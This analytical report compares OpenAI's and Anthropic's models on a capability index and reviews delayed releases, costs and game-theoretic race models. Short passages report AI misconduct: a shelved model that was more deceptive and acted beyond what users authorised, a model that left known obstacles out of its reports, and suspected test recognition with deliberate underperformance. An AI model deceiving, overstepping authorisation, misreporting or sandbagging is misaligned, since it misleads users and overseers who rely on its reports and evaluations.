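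Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. To get consistent axes, the researchers had to assume that experts were at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model was likely to be better than its predecessor in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption matters for comparing labs, because the profile of a new Claude or GPT model with few results is based partly on earlier models in its family.

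In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, measure something separate from other benchmarks. The main analysis used 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with results on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. One factor, similar to a principal component, accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Removing the part of each score predictable from release date lowered this to 59.6%, though the interval for the drop included zero.

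The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. The three factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks, so a single number misses a little useful information. The three factors lost their advantage with decision-tree methods, although those methods fitted the economic benchmarks less well overall. Zhu also left the only test with images out of the main analysis, which removes one of the areas where Claude and its rivals seemed to differ most.

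More complicated models of ability can predict results less accurately. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using question-level results from more than 4,000 open models. The best at predicting held-out answers had one general factor plus an uncorrelated factor for each benchmark. Its average error was 0.21, against 0.23 for a single factor. Letting the benchmark factors correlate improved the fit to the original data but raised the error on held-out answers to 0.32. The data didn't include OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. If the result carries over to them, a general score with a small correction for each field would describe them better than either one number or a complicated map of overlapping skills.

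### How weights can reverse the order

Any overall score needs weights for its fields, whether someone chooses them or they follow from the benchmarks. Suppose Lab X scores 164 on software and 156 on mathematics, while Lab Y scores 158 and 161. If software has weight w and mathematics has the remaining 1 − w, then:

Lab X's lead = 6w − 5(1 − w) = 11w − 5

The two labs are level when w is 5/11, or about 45%. The last column below assumes an independent standard error of 2 points in each field score:

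| Weight on software | Lab X | Lab Y | Lab X's lead | Probability that Lab X is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 157.6 | 160.4 | −2.8 | 11% |
| 40% | 159.2 | 159.8 | −0.6 | 38% |
| 50% | 160.0 | 159.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 162.4 | 158.6 | 3.8 | 95% |

An index with equal weights would rank Lab X first, and one with slightly more weight on mathematics would rank Lab Y first. More testing would narrow the errors but wouldn't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what the score is for. If Lab X were ahead in both fields, it would rank first under any weights, so it makes sense to check whether one lab leads in every field before arguing about the weights.

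Indices for different fields can share tests, which makes them less informative as a group than they look. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists medical, engineering and economics indices, built from five, seven and four tests respectively. All three include AA-Omniscience, AA-Briefcase and HLE-Diamond. A lab that does well on those tests will tend to do well on all three indices, so its leads on them aren't independent pieces of evidence.

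### When to use a profile instead

A profile, which scores each field separately, should replace the single score when the labs rank differently across fields and those differences are larger than the errors. It is also better when a decision concerns only one field. A government worried about hacking should look at the cybersecurity index, since the ECI barely covers the subject.

Companies that buy AI models often have a narrow use in mind. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes the case of Harvey, a legal AI company that originally used only OpenAI's models. In 2025, Harvey tested several labs' models on legal work and found that Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis. Harvey added models from Google and Anthropic and now uses different labs' models for different tasks.

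Even a score for a single field can be too broad. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied on average. But their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points. A software company choosing between them would learn more from trying both on its own work than from comparing their averages.

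The single score is still the better tool for tracking the two labs' general progress over time. It draws on more results than the field scores, so it is less noisy, and the field scores can't show whether software has improved faster than mathematics over several years. But when two labs are within a few points of each other, the chart should include their field scores, because a different mix of tests could reverse their order.

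## What released models leave out

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 gave Anthropic its 5-point lead on the ECI, and Epoch AI's index scored the two models about equally. OpenAI can't have built the model in eight days, and its staff had been using it before the release. Anthropic did lead in what customers could use, but OpenAI probably already had a model about as good as Fable 5.2. Release histories show what each lab has offered to the public, which can differ a lot from what it has in-house.

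### The dates in a model's life

A model has at least four dates: when the lab finishes training it, when staff start using it, when selected partners get access, and when everyone else does. The OpenAI and Anthropic trajectories use the last date.

Even the end of training is hard to identify, because pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, is followed by further training and testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model* describes a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks". Counting from the end of pretraining therefore overstates how long a lab has had a usable model.

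General release can also happen in steps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI gave some cybersecurity customers access to the model on 3 September 2026 and promised it later to other customers, except those on the free or cheapest plans. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by four companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that companies have sometimes released models in those places late or not at all. A lab's progress may therefore look different to a customer in London than to one in San Francisco.

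### How many points a delay can hide

At 14 points a year, one month of delay hides about 1.2 points. For a comparison of two labs, the difference between their delays matters more than the delays themselves. Writing each gap as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic:

gap between in-house models ≈ gap between released models + rate × (OpenAI's delay − Anthropic's delay)

If both labs wait three months to release their models, the gap between their in-house models on 1 March is the gap between their released models on 1 June. But if Anthropic waits three months and OpenAI waits one, the released scores overstate OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic by 2.3 points. OpenAI's leads on 24 February 2025 (0.9 points), 24 November 2025 (0.3) and 5 February 2026 (1.2) were all smaller than that. Its average lead of 4.4 points between December 2024 and June 2026 would disappear only if Anthropic had held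 its models back nearly four months longer than OpenAI.

The formula gives an average, but labs improve in jumps, so on any given day a lab is hiding either nothing or its entire next improvement. According to the formula, two labs' delays must differ by more than four months to hide a 5-point lead. In November 2026, however, a single release closed a gap of that size in eight days.

### Models missing from the 2026 trajectories

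Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it publicly four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Outside testers evaluated the model in March, but Epoch AI's September table has no row for it, and Anthropic's trajectory stays below 158 until Claude Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic's private version of the index gives a rough estimate of what the table leaves out. Mythos Preview scored 2.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on that version. Opus 4.8 has 157.7 on the public index, so Mythos Preview would score about 160.5 there if a point is worth about the same on both scales. OpenAI's best released model was at 156.2 in late February and 158.6 from 5 March until 23 April. From late February to 23 April, Anthropic may therefore have had a model 2 to 4 points better than anything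 OpenAI had released, while the public trajectories showed OpenAI ahead.

This estimate is uncertain because few tests link the two scales, and the version that staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic scored. It also compares Anthropic's in-house model with OpenAI's released ones, which is unfair to OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, must have existed before its release on 23 April. If OpenAI's staff had been using it for two months by then, the two labs got models of about the same capability in the same week.

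Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, but OpenAI scored higher on the ECI throughout that period. Mythos Preview can explain only part of the disagreement, because the consensus began forming before the model was in use, and Anthropic's lead was strongest in coding tools. Second Thoughts also reports speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5 without much polish. If that is true, some of OpenAI's 5.8-point lead in April came from a shorter delay before release.

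A cancelled release creates a different gap in the data. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to act beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI did release two other models from the 6.1 series, Sol on 29 September and Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's line therefore stays flat from GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, although the company had built another flagship in between. If the shelved model's score fell between the scores of those two, releasing it would have raised OpenAI's line by up to 5 points several weeks earlier and reduced Anthropic's November lead.

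Some models reach only approved customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable has strong safeguards, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Analysts could plot such models on a second line, using the dates when partners got access. Adding them to the line for publicly released models would credit a lab with models that most customers can't use.

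Governments can add to the delay. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI first showed the model to a small group of partners at the US administration's request. A presidential order asked companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. If both labs wait 30 days, each lab's released models understate its progress by about 1.2 points, and the gap between the labs barely changes. The suspension of Fable 5 affected only Anthropic. AI Futures Notes says the restrictions may have delayed Anthropic's own use of the model in addition to reducing its sales.

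### Estimating each lab's delay

Public estimates of these delays are rough. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* estimates that leading models spend "months" inside a company before release. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, note that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. They believe competition has since made labs release models fairly quickly after training and testing, though Mythos Preview is a large exception.

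Buck and Anders also estimate that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Converting this to 2.9 points, at 14 points a year, would be a mistake because the estimate is a personal guess about the value of all inside information, and they consider knowledge of safety work more important than early news of a model's abilities. The estimate also covers the industry as a whole, whereas comparing labs requires a separate figure for each.

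Release delays may grow again if one lab gets far enough ahead to withhold its best model without losing customers. The scores of released models would then be least reliable when the true lead was largest.

Better estimates would need the date staff first used each model and a score for that version. Buck and Anders note that California's SB 53 already requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on internal deployment. OpenAI now has its own version of the ECI, but thezvi thinks it contains too few models to tell whether GPT-6.2 is above the trend. Each lab could score unreleased models on its private index, but outsiders could compare the results only if the two indexes shared enough tests.

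### Training compute and cost

The ECI does not account for training compute, so two labs could both score 160 even if one had used three times as much compute as the other. The lab that had used less would be better placed to improve by using more. Identifying that lab would require the number of operations used in each training run, and preferably in the earlier experiments too. Epoch AI's table of models has a column for training compute, but it lacks figures for some models, such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Legal thresholds reveal little, since a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and one trained with ten times as many are both above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

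Cost for a given capability is easier to study because labs publish their prices, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. OpenAI cut Astra's token prices by 20% with GPT-6.2, and on one set of professional projects the new model produced 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor. Together these changes cut the cost of output on those projects by about 38%, nearly twice the cut in token prices.

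Comparing the cost of rival models takes more care. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Astra at a setting called "xhigh". It also reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine that used a fallback model.

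Those nine tasks could change the score comparison a lot. If Fable got 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be anywhere from 46% to 54%, so Astra's lead could be as small as 1.8 points or as large as 9.2. The difference in effort probably affects the cost comparison less. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 was 28% cheaper at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest. A similar saving here would raise Astra's cost only from 5% of Fable's to 7%.

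More importantly, the cost ratio depends on the task. On a legal test, OpenAI put Astra's cost at about a sixth of Fable's rather than a twentieth. Buyers need an independent tester to run both models on the same tasks and plot score against cost at every effort setting. Artificial Analysis publishes some of this information. We can't tell from public prices what the labs themselves pay to run their models.

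### How much of the research AI does

If AI speeds up one lab's research more than its rival's, today's gap between them may not predict next year's. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of this, but they measure different things. With its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. OpenAI tests whether a model's capabilities reach a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model to reach that threshold, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

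OpenAI bases the decision on five tests. A model has to find out why real research experiments failed, write faster low-level programs for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and build machine-learning systems for competition problems. thezvi considers five tests too few to assess a model well unless OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model, and would like the company to look harder at why some scores fell.

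A lab could have a model that passes all five tests and still let people direct every project. The lab would reach OpenAI's threshold but score close to zero on an index of work led by AI. Neither measure shows how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the AI's work or experiments had to wait for computing power.

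The best evidence would come from giving researchers at both labs similar projects, choosing at random who may use AI, and measuring how long the projects take. Neither lab has published such a comparison. For now, the two measures can show change within each company but not which company benefits more from AI.

### Revenue, real work and safety

A high score doesn't show that a lab makes money. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that no lab has defined in a filing what winning would mean. Audited accounts would show which lab earns more. Listed companies have to publish them, so Anthropic's should be available first. In mid-November its stock-market debut was days away, while OpenAI had postponed its own until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

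A model with a leading score may still be unable to do a person's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Capability scores don't measure safety, so an ECI score for GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't have shown why OpenAI shelved it. Each lab reports safety tests in its system cards, mostly by comparing a new model with its own earlier ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its own alignment measures, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These results can't be used to rank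 the two companies, because each used its own measures and its own models as the baseline.

It would help if outside examiners ran the same tests on both labs' models. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR were among those that tested Fable 5.2 before release. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under agreed rules for publication. How useful this is to outsiders will depend on what the examiners can publish and on whether Anthropic's examiners run comparable tests.

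All such results are harder to trust when models can recognise tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and the problem can also affect capability scores. OpenAI's tests showed little change in the model's biological abilities, while those by the testing company Sequitur Research showed large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised a test and underperformed, deliberately or not. The two sets of tests may have measured different skills, but if thezvi is right, even a released model can have abilities that its score doesn't reflect.

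### Which questions the scale answers

| Question | Does the ECI answer it? | What else would help, and is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose best released model is more capable in general? | Yes, within the margin of error | More test results; mostly public |
| How long did one lab take to match the other's released model? | Yes, though near-misses can add months | Exact release dates; public |
| Which lab is improving faster? | In part | More releases and an agreed starting date; public over time |
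| Whose models are better at coding or mathematics? | In part | Separate scores for each field; public |
| Can a model do an employee's work? | In part | Trials on real tasks; a few are public |
| Who has the best model in-house? | No | Dates and scores for unreleased models; rarely public |
| Who needs less computation to train a model of a given quality? | No | Training compute; mostly private |
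| Whose model is cheaper for a given quality? | No | Cost per task on matched tests; partly public |
| Whose research gains more from AI? | No | Trials with and without AI; not public |
| Who earns more? | No | Audited accounts; due from Anthropic first |
| Whose models are safer? | No | The same outside tests on both labs' models; partly public |

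## How a measured lead affects competition between labs

A lab that knows it is ahead might use its lead to test its AI models for longer, or it might test them less for fear of losing the lead. Researchers study this choice with formal models of technology races, in which competitors weigh speed against safety. Many of these formal models describe rival governments or a single race to a very powerful AI, so researchers need to adapt them before applying them to OpenAI and Anthropic.

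### A race for a single prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

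Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team gets slightly less than s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It has no reason to compete once these are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by undercutting it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, for example, a leader with a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a rival with a level just below 0.4. The leader has to drop to 0.1, where the rival could win only by giving up safety entirely.

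| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

A large lead makes this race much safer, and so does lower enmity.

### When knowing about rivals raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that capability matters much more than skimping on precautions. For two teams with full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

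| µ | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The first column hardly applies to labs, which test their own models. Comparing the other two shows what publishing everyone's capability would do. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, but such a team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams also take big risks if they are close in capability, which happens far more often than both teams being weak.

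The result that full knowledge raises the chance of disaster depends on strong assumptions. At an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge raises the chance from 5% to 12% when µ = 4, but lowers it from 56% to 42% when µ = 1. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that last assumption. In their model, luck also matters:

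probability that team 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the constant 2.718, k is a team's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. The formula is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses for benchmark scores, with m in place of the slope. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, a close rival gains too little from skimping on safety to justify the risk, and a team that learns it is far behind competes less.

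Sales suggest that the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic isn't very decisive so far. OpenAI led on the ECI from December 2025 to June 2026, yet Ramp's business customers were spending more on Anthropic's models during those months. On this model, a less decisive contest favours publishing scores. But m could rise sharply if labs came to believe that a small lead in automating AI research would decide the contest permanently.

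### Laggards who gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A one-round version shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, which costs it e, while a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability d, wins with probability w, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is the better choice when:

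d < (d + w) × e

If d is 10% and w is 20%, the laggard gambles whenever enmity is above 0.33. If w is only 2%, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.83. A weak laggard therefore usually waits, while a capable one that badly wants to win gambles.

If the capable laggard catches up, it can reach the same performance with a technology it understands better, so the shared risk falls. This reverses the pattern in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a close race is always the most dangerous kind. The results differ because a laggard far enough behind has no chance of winning in the older model but can still win by luck in the newer one.

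In some of the three-player examples in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a race with two leaders and one laggard is safer than either a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. The labs roughly fit the first pattern in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level and Google was about six months behind the trend. But the result holds only when enmity and the laggard's capability are both moderate, and nobody has measured either for these companies.

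Experiments can test whether people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

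The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant without first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that being behind makes them reckless. The setback also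 harmed only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in the other models a disaster harms everyone.

### What an ECI gap could stand for

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's advantage in capability before either team chooses its precautions determines how safe the leader can be. The ECI scores released models, for which the labs have already chosen their precautions, so an ECI gap is closer to a difference in capability minus safety (c − s). Suppose Lab X has a capability of 1.0 and chooses a safety of 0.5, while Lab Y has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety of 0.1. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so Lab Y appears to be ahead because it was less careful.

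The model and ECI also use different units. One unit of capability in the model is the amount a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety, so converting ECI points requires knowing how much progress that would be. If complete safety added six months to the development of each AI model, a lab progressing at 14 points a year would give up 7 points, and Anthropic's 5-point lead in November 2026 would equal 0.71 units. If it added three years, the lab would give up 42 points, and the same lead would equal only 0.12 units. At full enmity, the leader's chance of disaster would be 29% in the first case and 88% in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, or whether complete safety is possible at all.

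With µ = 4, full enmity and full knowledge, the chance of disaster also rises with the number of teams, from 23% with two to 45% with five, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. A chart of only OpenAI and Anthropic would not show this effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

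Real labs know something about their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, but measurement error keeps them from knowing everything. In June 2026, for example, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have been sure from the public scores whether it was ahead.

Competition between AI labs differs most from a single-prize race in that it continues after one lab takes the lead. The lead on the ECI has passed between companies 11 times since February 2024. A lab that loses one round can keep selling its models and try again, so losing should be less damaging than in a race that only one team can win.

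### Racing for profits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the prize with a stream of profits, which suits repeated releases better. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the better of the two firms' capabilities is above the level that safety research has reached, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits for good. Before that, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate:

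profit = e^(αA − βB)

where e is again the constant. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, which is smaller than α.

Whether racing or joint restraint is stable depends on the risk of disaster. In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and λ has two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When λ is below 0.5, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. When λ is above 1, joint restraint is stable but endless racing is not. Between the thresholds, both are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

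In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, the leader would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down against a rival that always races than by racing too, so it races. Both firms would be better off if both held back. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less by keeping pace with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms can sustain restraint at much lower levels of risk.

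In this model, the follower races until it catches up, and then the two firms advance together at the pace of safety research. Restraint therefore doesn't require a large lead, and a close contest can be safe if each firm can see what the other is doing.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay. A firm can then break away in secret and build up a lead before its rival reacts. Using their formula with the constant risk above and a discount rate of 3, which they use in their own examples, the longest delay that restraint can survive is:

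| Disaster rate λ | Longest delay | What a racing firm could gain in that time if its rival stood still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Restraint fails at any delay | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | Profits up by about 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | Profits more than triple |
| 1 or more | Restraint survives any delay | – |

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody knows the real rates, but they show that delay matters a lot in the middle range. For the ECI, the delay is the time a model spends in-house plus the time testers need to score it. It was more than six months for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using in February 2026 and which was still missing from Epoch AI's September table.

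In some models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if a rival will deploy in any case, with a probability p of a catastrophe that harms everyone by D. A firm that deploys first expects its prize minus pD, and a firm that waits expects no prize minus pD. The expected harm is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do better because one firm's restraint can change what the other does.

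### Company policies that depend on rivals

Three published policies tie a lab's conduct to its position or to what its rivals do. They depend on different facts, and a capability scale helps with only one of them.

The oldest such promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. An ECI score doesn't measure the probability of reaching that goal, so even a rival 20 points ahead wouldn't trigger the promise unless OpenAI also judged that the rival met those conditions.

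The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in a field if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that field and no comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, say publicly that it is making the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. The general ECI is of little use for confirming such a release because it hardly covers hacking. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index would help assess the rival's capability, but none of these scales measures safeguards.

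Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

To justify a pause on these terms, a lead should be real and large enough to remain after the pause. Given the errors in the June 2026 scores, a lab needs a measured lead of about 4.4 points to be 95% sure that it is ahead. At the recent pace, a three-month pause would reduce that lead by 3.5 points. A lab that wanted to be 95% sure of still leading afterwards would therefore need a measured lead of about 8 points. OpenAI reached that level once, when it led Anthropic by 8.4 points in December 2024, and Anthropic has never reached it.

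Anthropic came closest to a significant lead in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead by 5 points. If that lead had shrunk to 1.5 points after a three-month pause, there would have been about a 69% chance that Anthropic was still ahead. But OpenAI probably already had a model about as good in-house, so anyone who called the lead significant based on public scores would probably have been wrong about the companies' real positions.

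A lab can estimate its lead somewhat better than the public can, since it knows its own unreleased models, but it still has to guess at its rival's. A rule that labs must pause only when their lead is significant also creates an awkward incentive. A lab that wants to keep going can cite the margin of error and say that its lead isn't significant, even while it advertises its model as the best. If two labs are nearly level and both follow this rule, neither will pause.

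### Proposals to slow down together

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Support for a slower pace grew over the year. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed coordination between companies, cooperation between countries and outside evaluators working inside the labs, and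 committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also voiced support, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

A shared capability scale could show whether the models that labs release are improving more slowly, but detecting the change could take months. Epoch AI's forecast for a record-setting model in November had a 90% range of about 6 points either way. If a lab promised to halve its pace from 14 points a year to 7 but kept going at full speed, its scores would take about ten months to rise 6 points above the promised path. More sensitive tests produce more false alarms. Ho and colleagues' acceleration test has a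 false-alarm rate of 38%, so it would be a poor basis for accusing a company of cheating.

A cap on scores would be simpler to state, but Epoch AI revises its scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was about 159 soon after its release and 161.7 in the September table. Under a cap of 160, OpenAI would have complied in the spring and been in breach by September without changing the model. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed set of tests and freezing each test's difficulty and slope, but models would eventually saturate those tests or learn their answers.

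A cap would also reverse the labs' incentives. The usual checks on scores assume that labs want to look strong. A lab close to a cap would want to look weak, so it might publish its worst results, recommend low-effort settings or train a model to do badly on the tests. Taking each model's best result, as Epoch AI does, would help against the first two tactics but not against training a model to do badly.

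Even perfect scores for released models would leave out development inside the companies, which is what most of these proposals aim to slow. A company could stop releasing models and carry on training them, which is why Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who track unreleased models. In terms of their model, such evaluators shorten the delay before a rival finds out. OpenAI's new arrangement with METR and three other organisations could have this effect if the evaluators are allowed to tell others how capable the unreleased models are.

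More transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* describes firms that can only stop permanently and that suspect their rivals might never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough. This result applies more to permanent halts than to the adjustable pace that Amodei proposes.

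In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety research. The ECI gives a rough measure of capability, but there is no measure of safety on the same scale, so nobody can calculate the gap or agree on when development may speed up again.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which applies a race model to the White House Accord, separates three reasons why a firm resists slowing down: the firm prefers profits now to profits later, bears only part of the harm from a disaster, and wants to beat its rivals. A shared measure addresses only the last reason, because it can show a firm that its rivals are slowing too. Making firms count the harm to everyone else would still require laws or liability.

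### Collusion and foreign competitors

An agreement between rivals to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel, and US antitrust law can treat it as illegal even when the companies have good intentions. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

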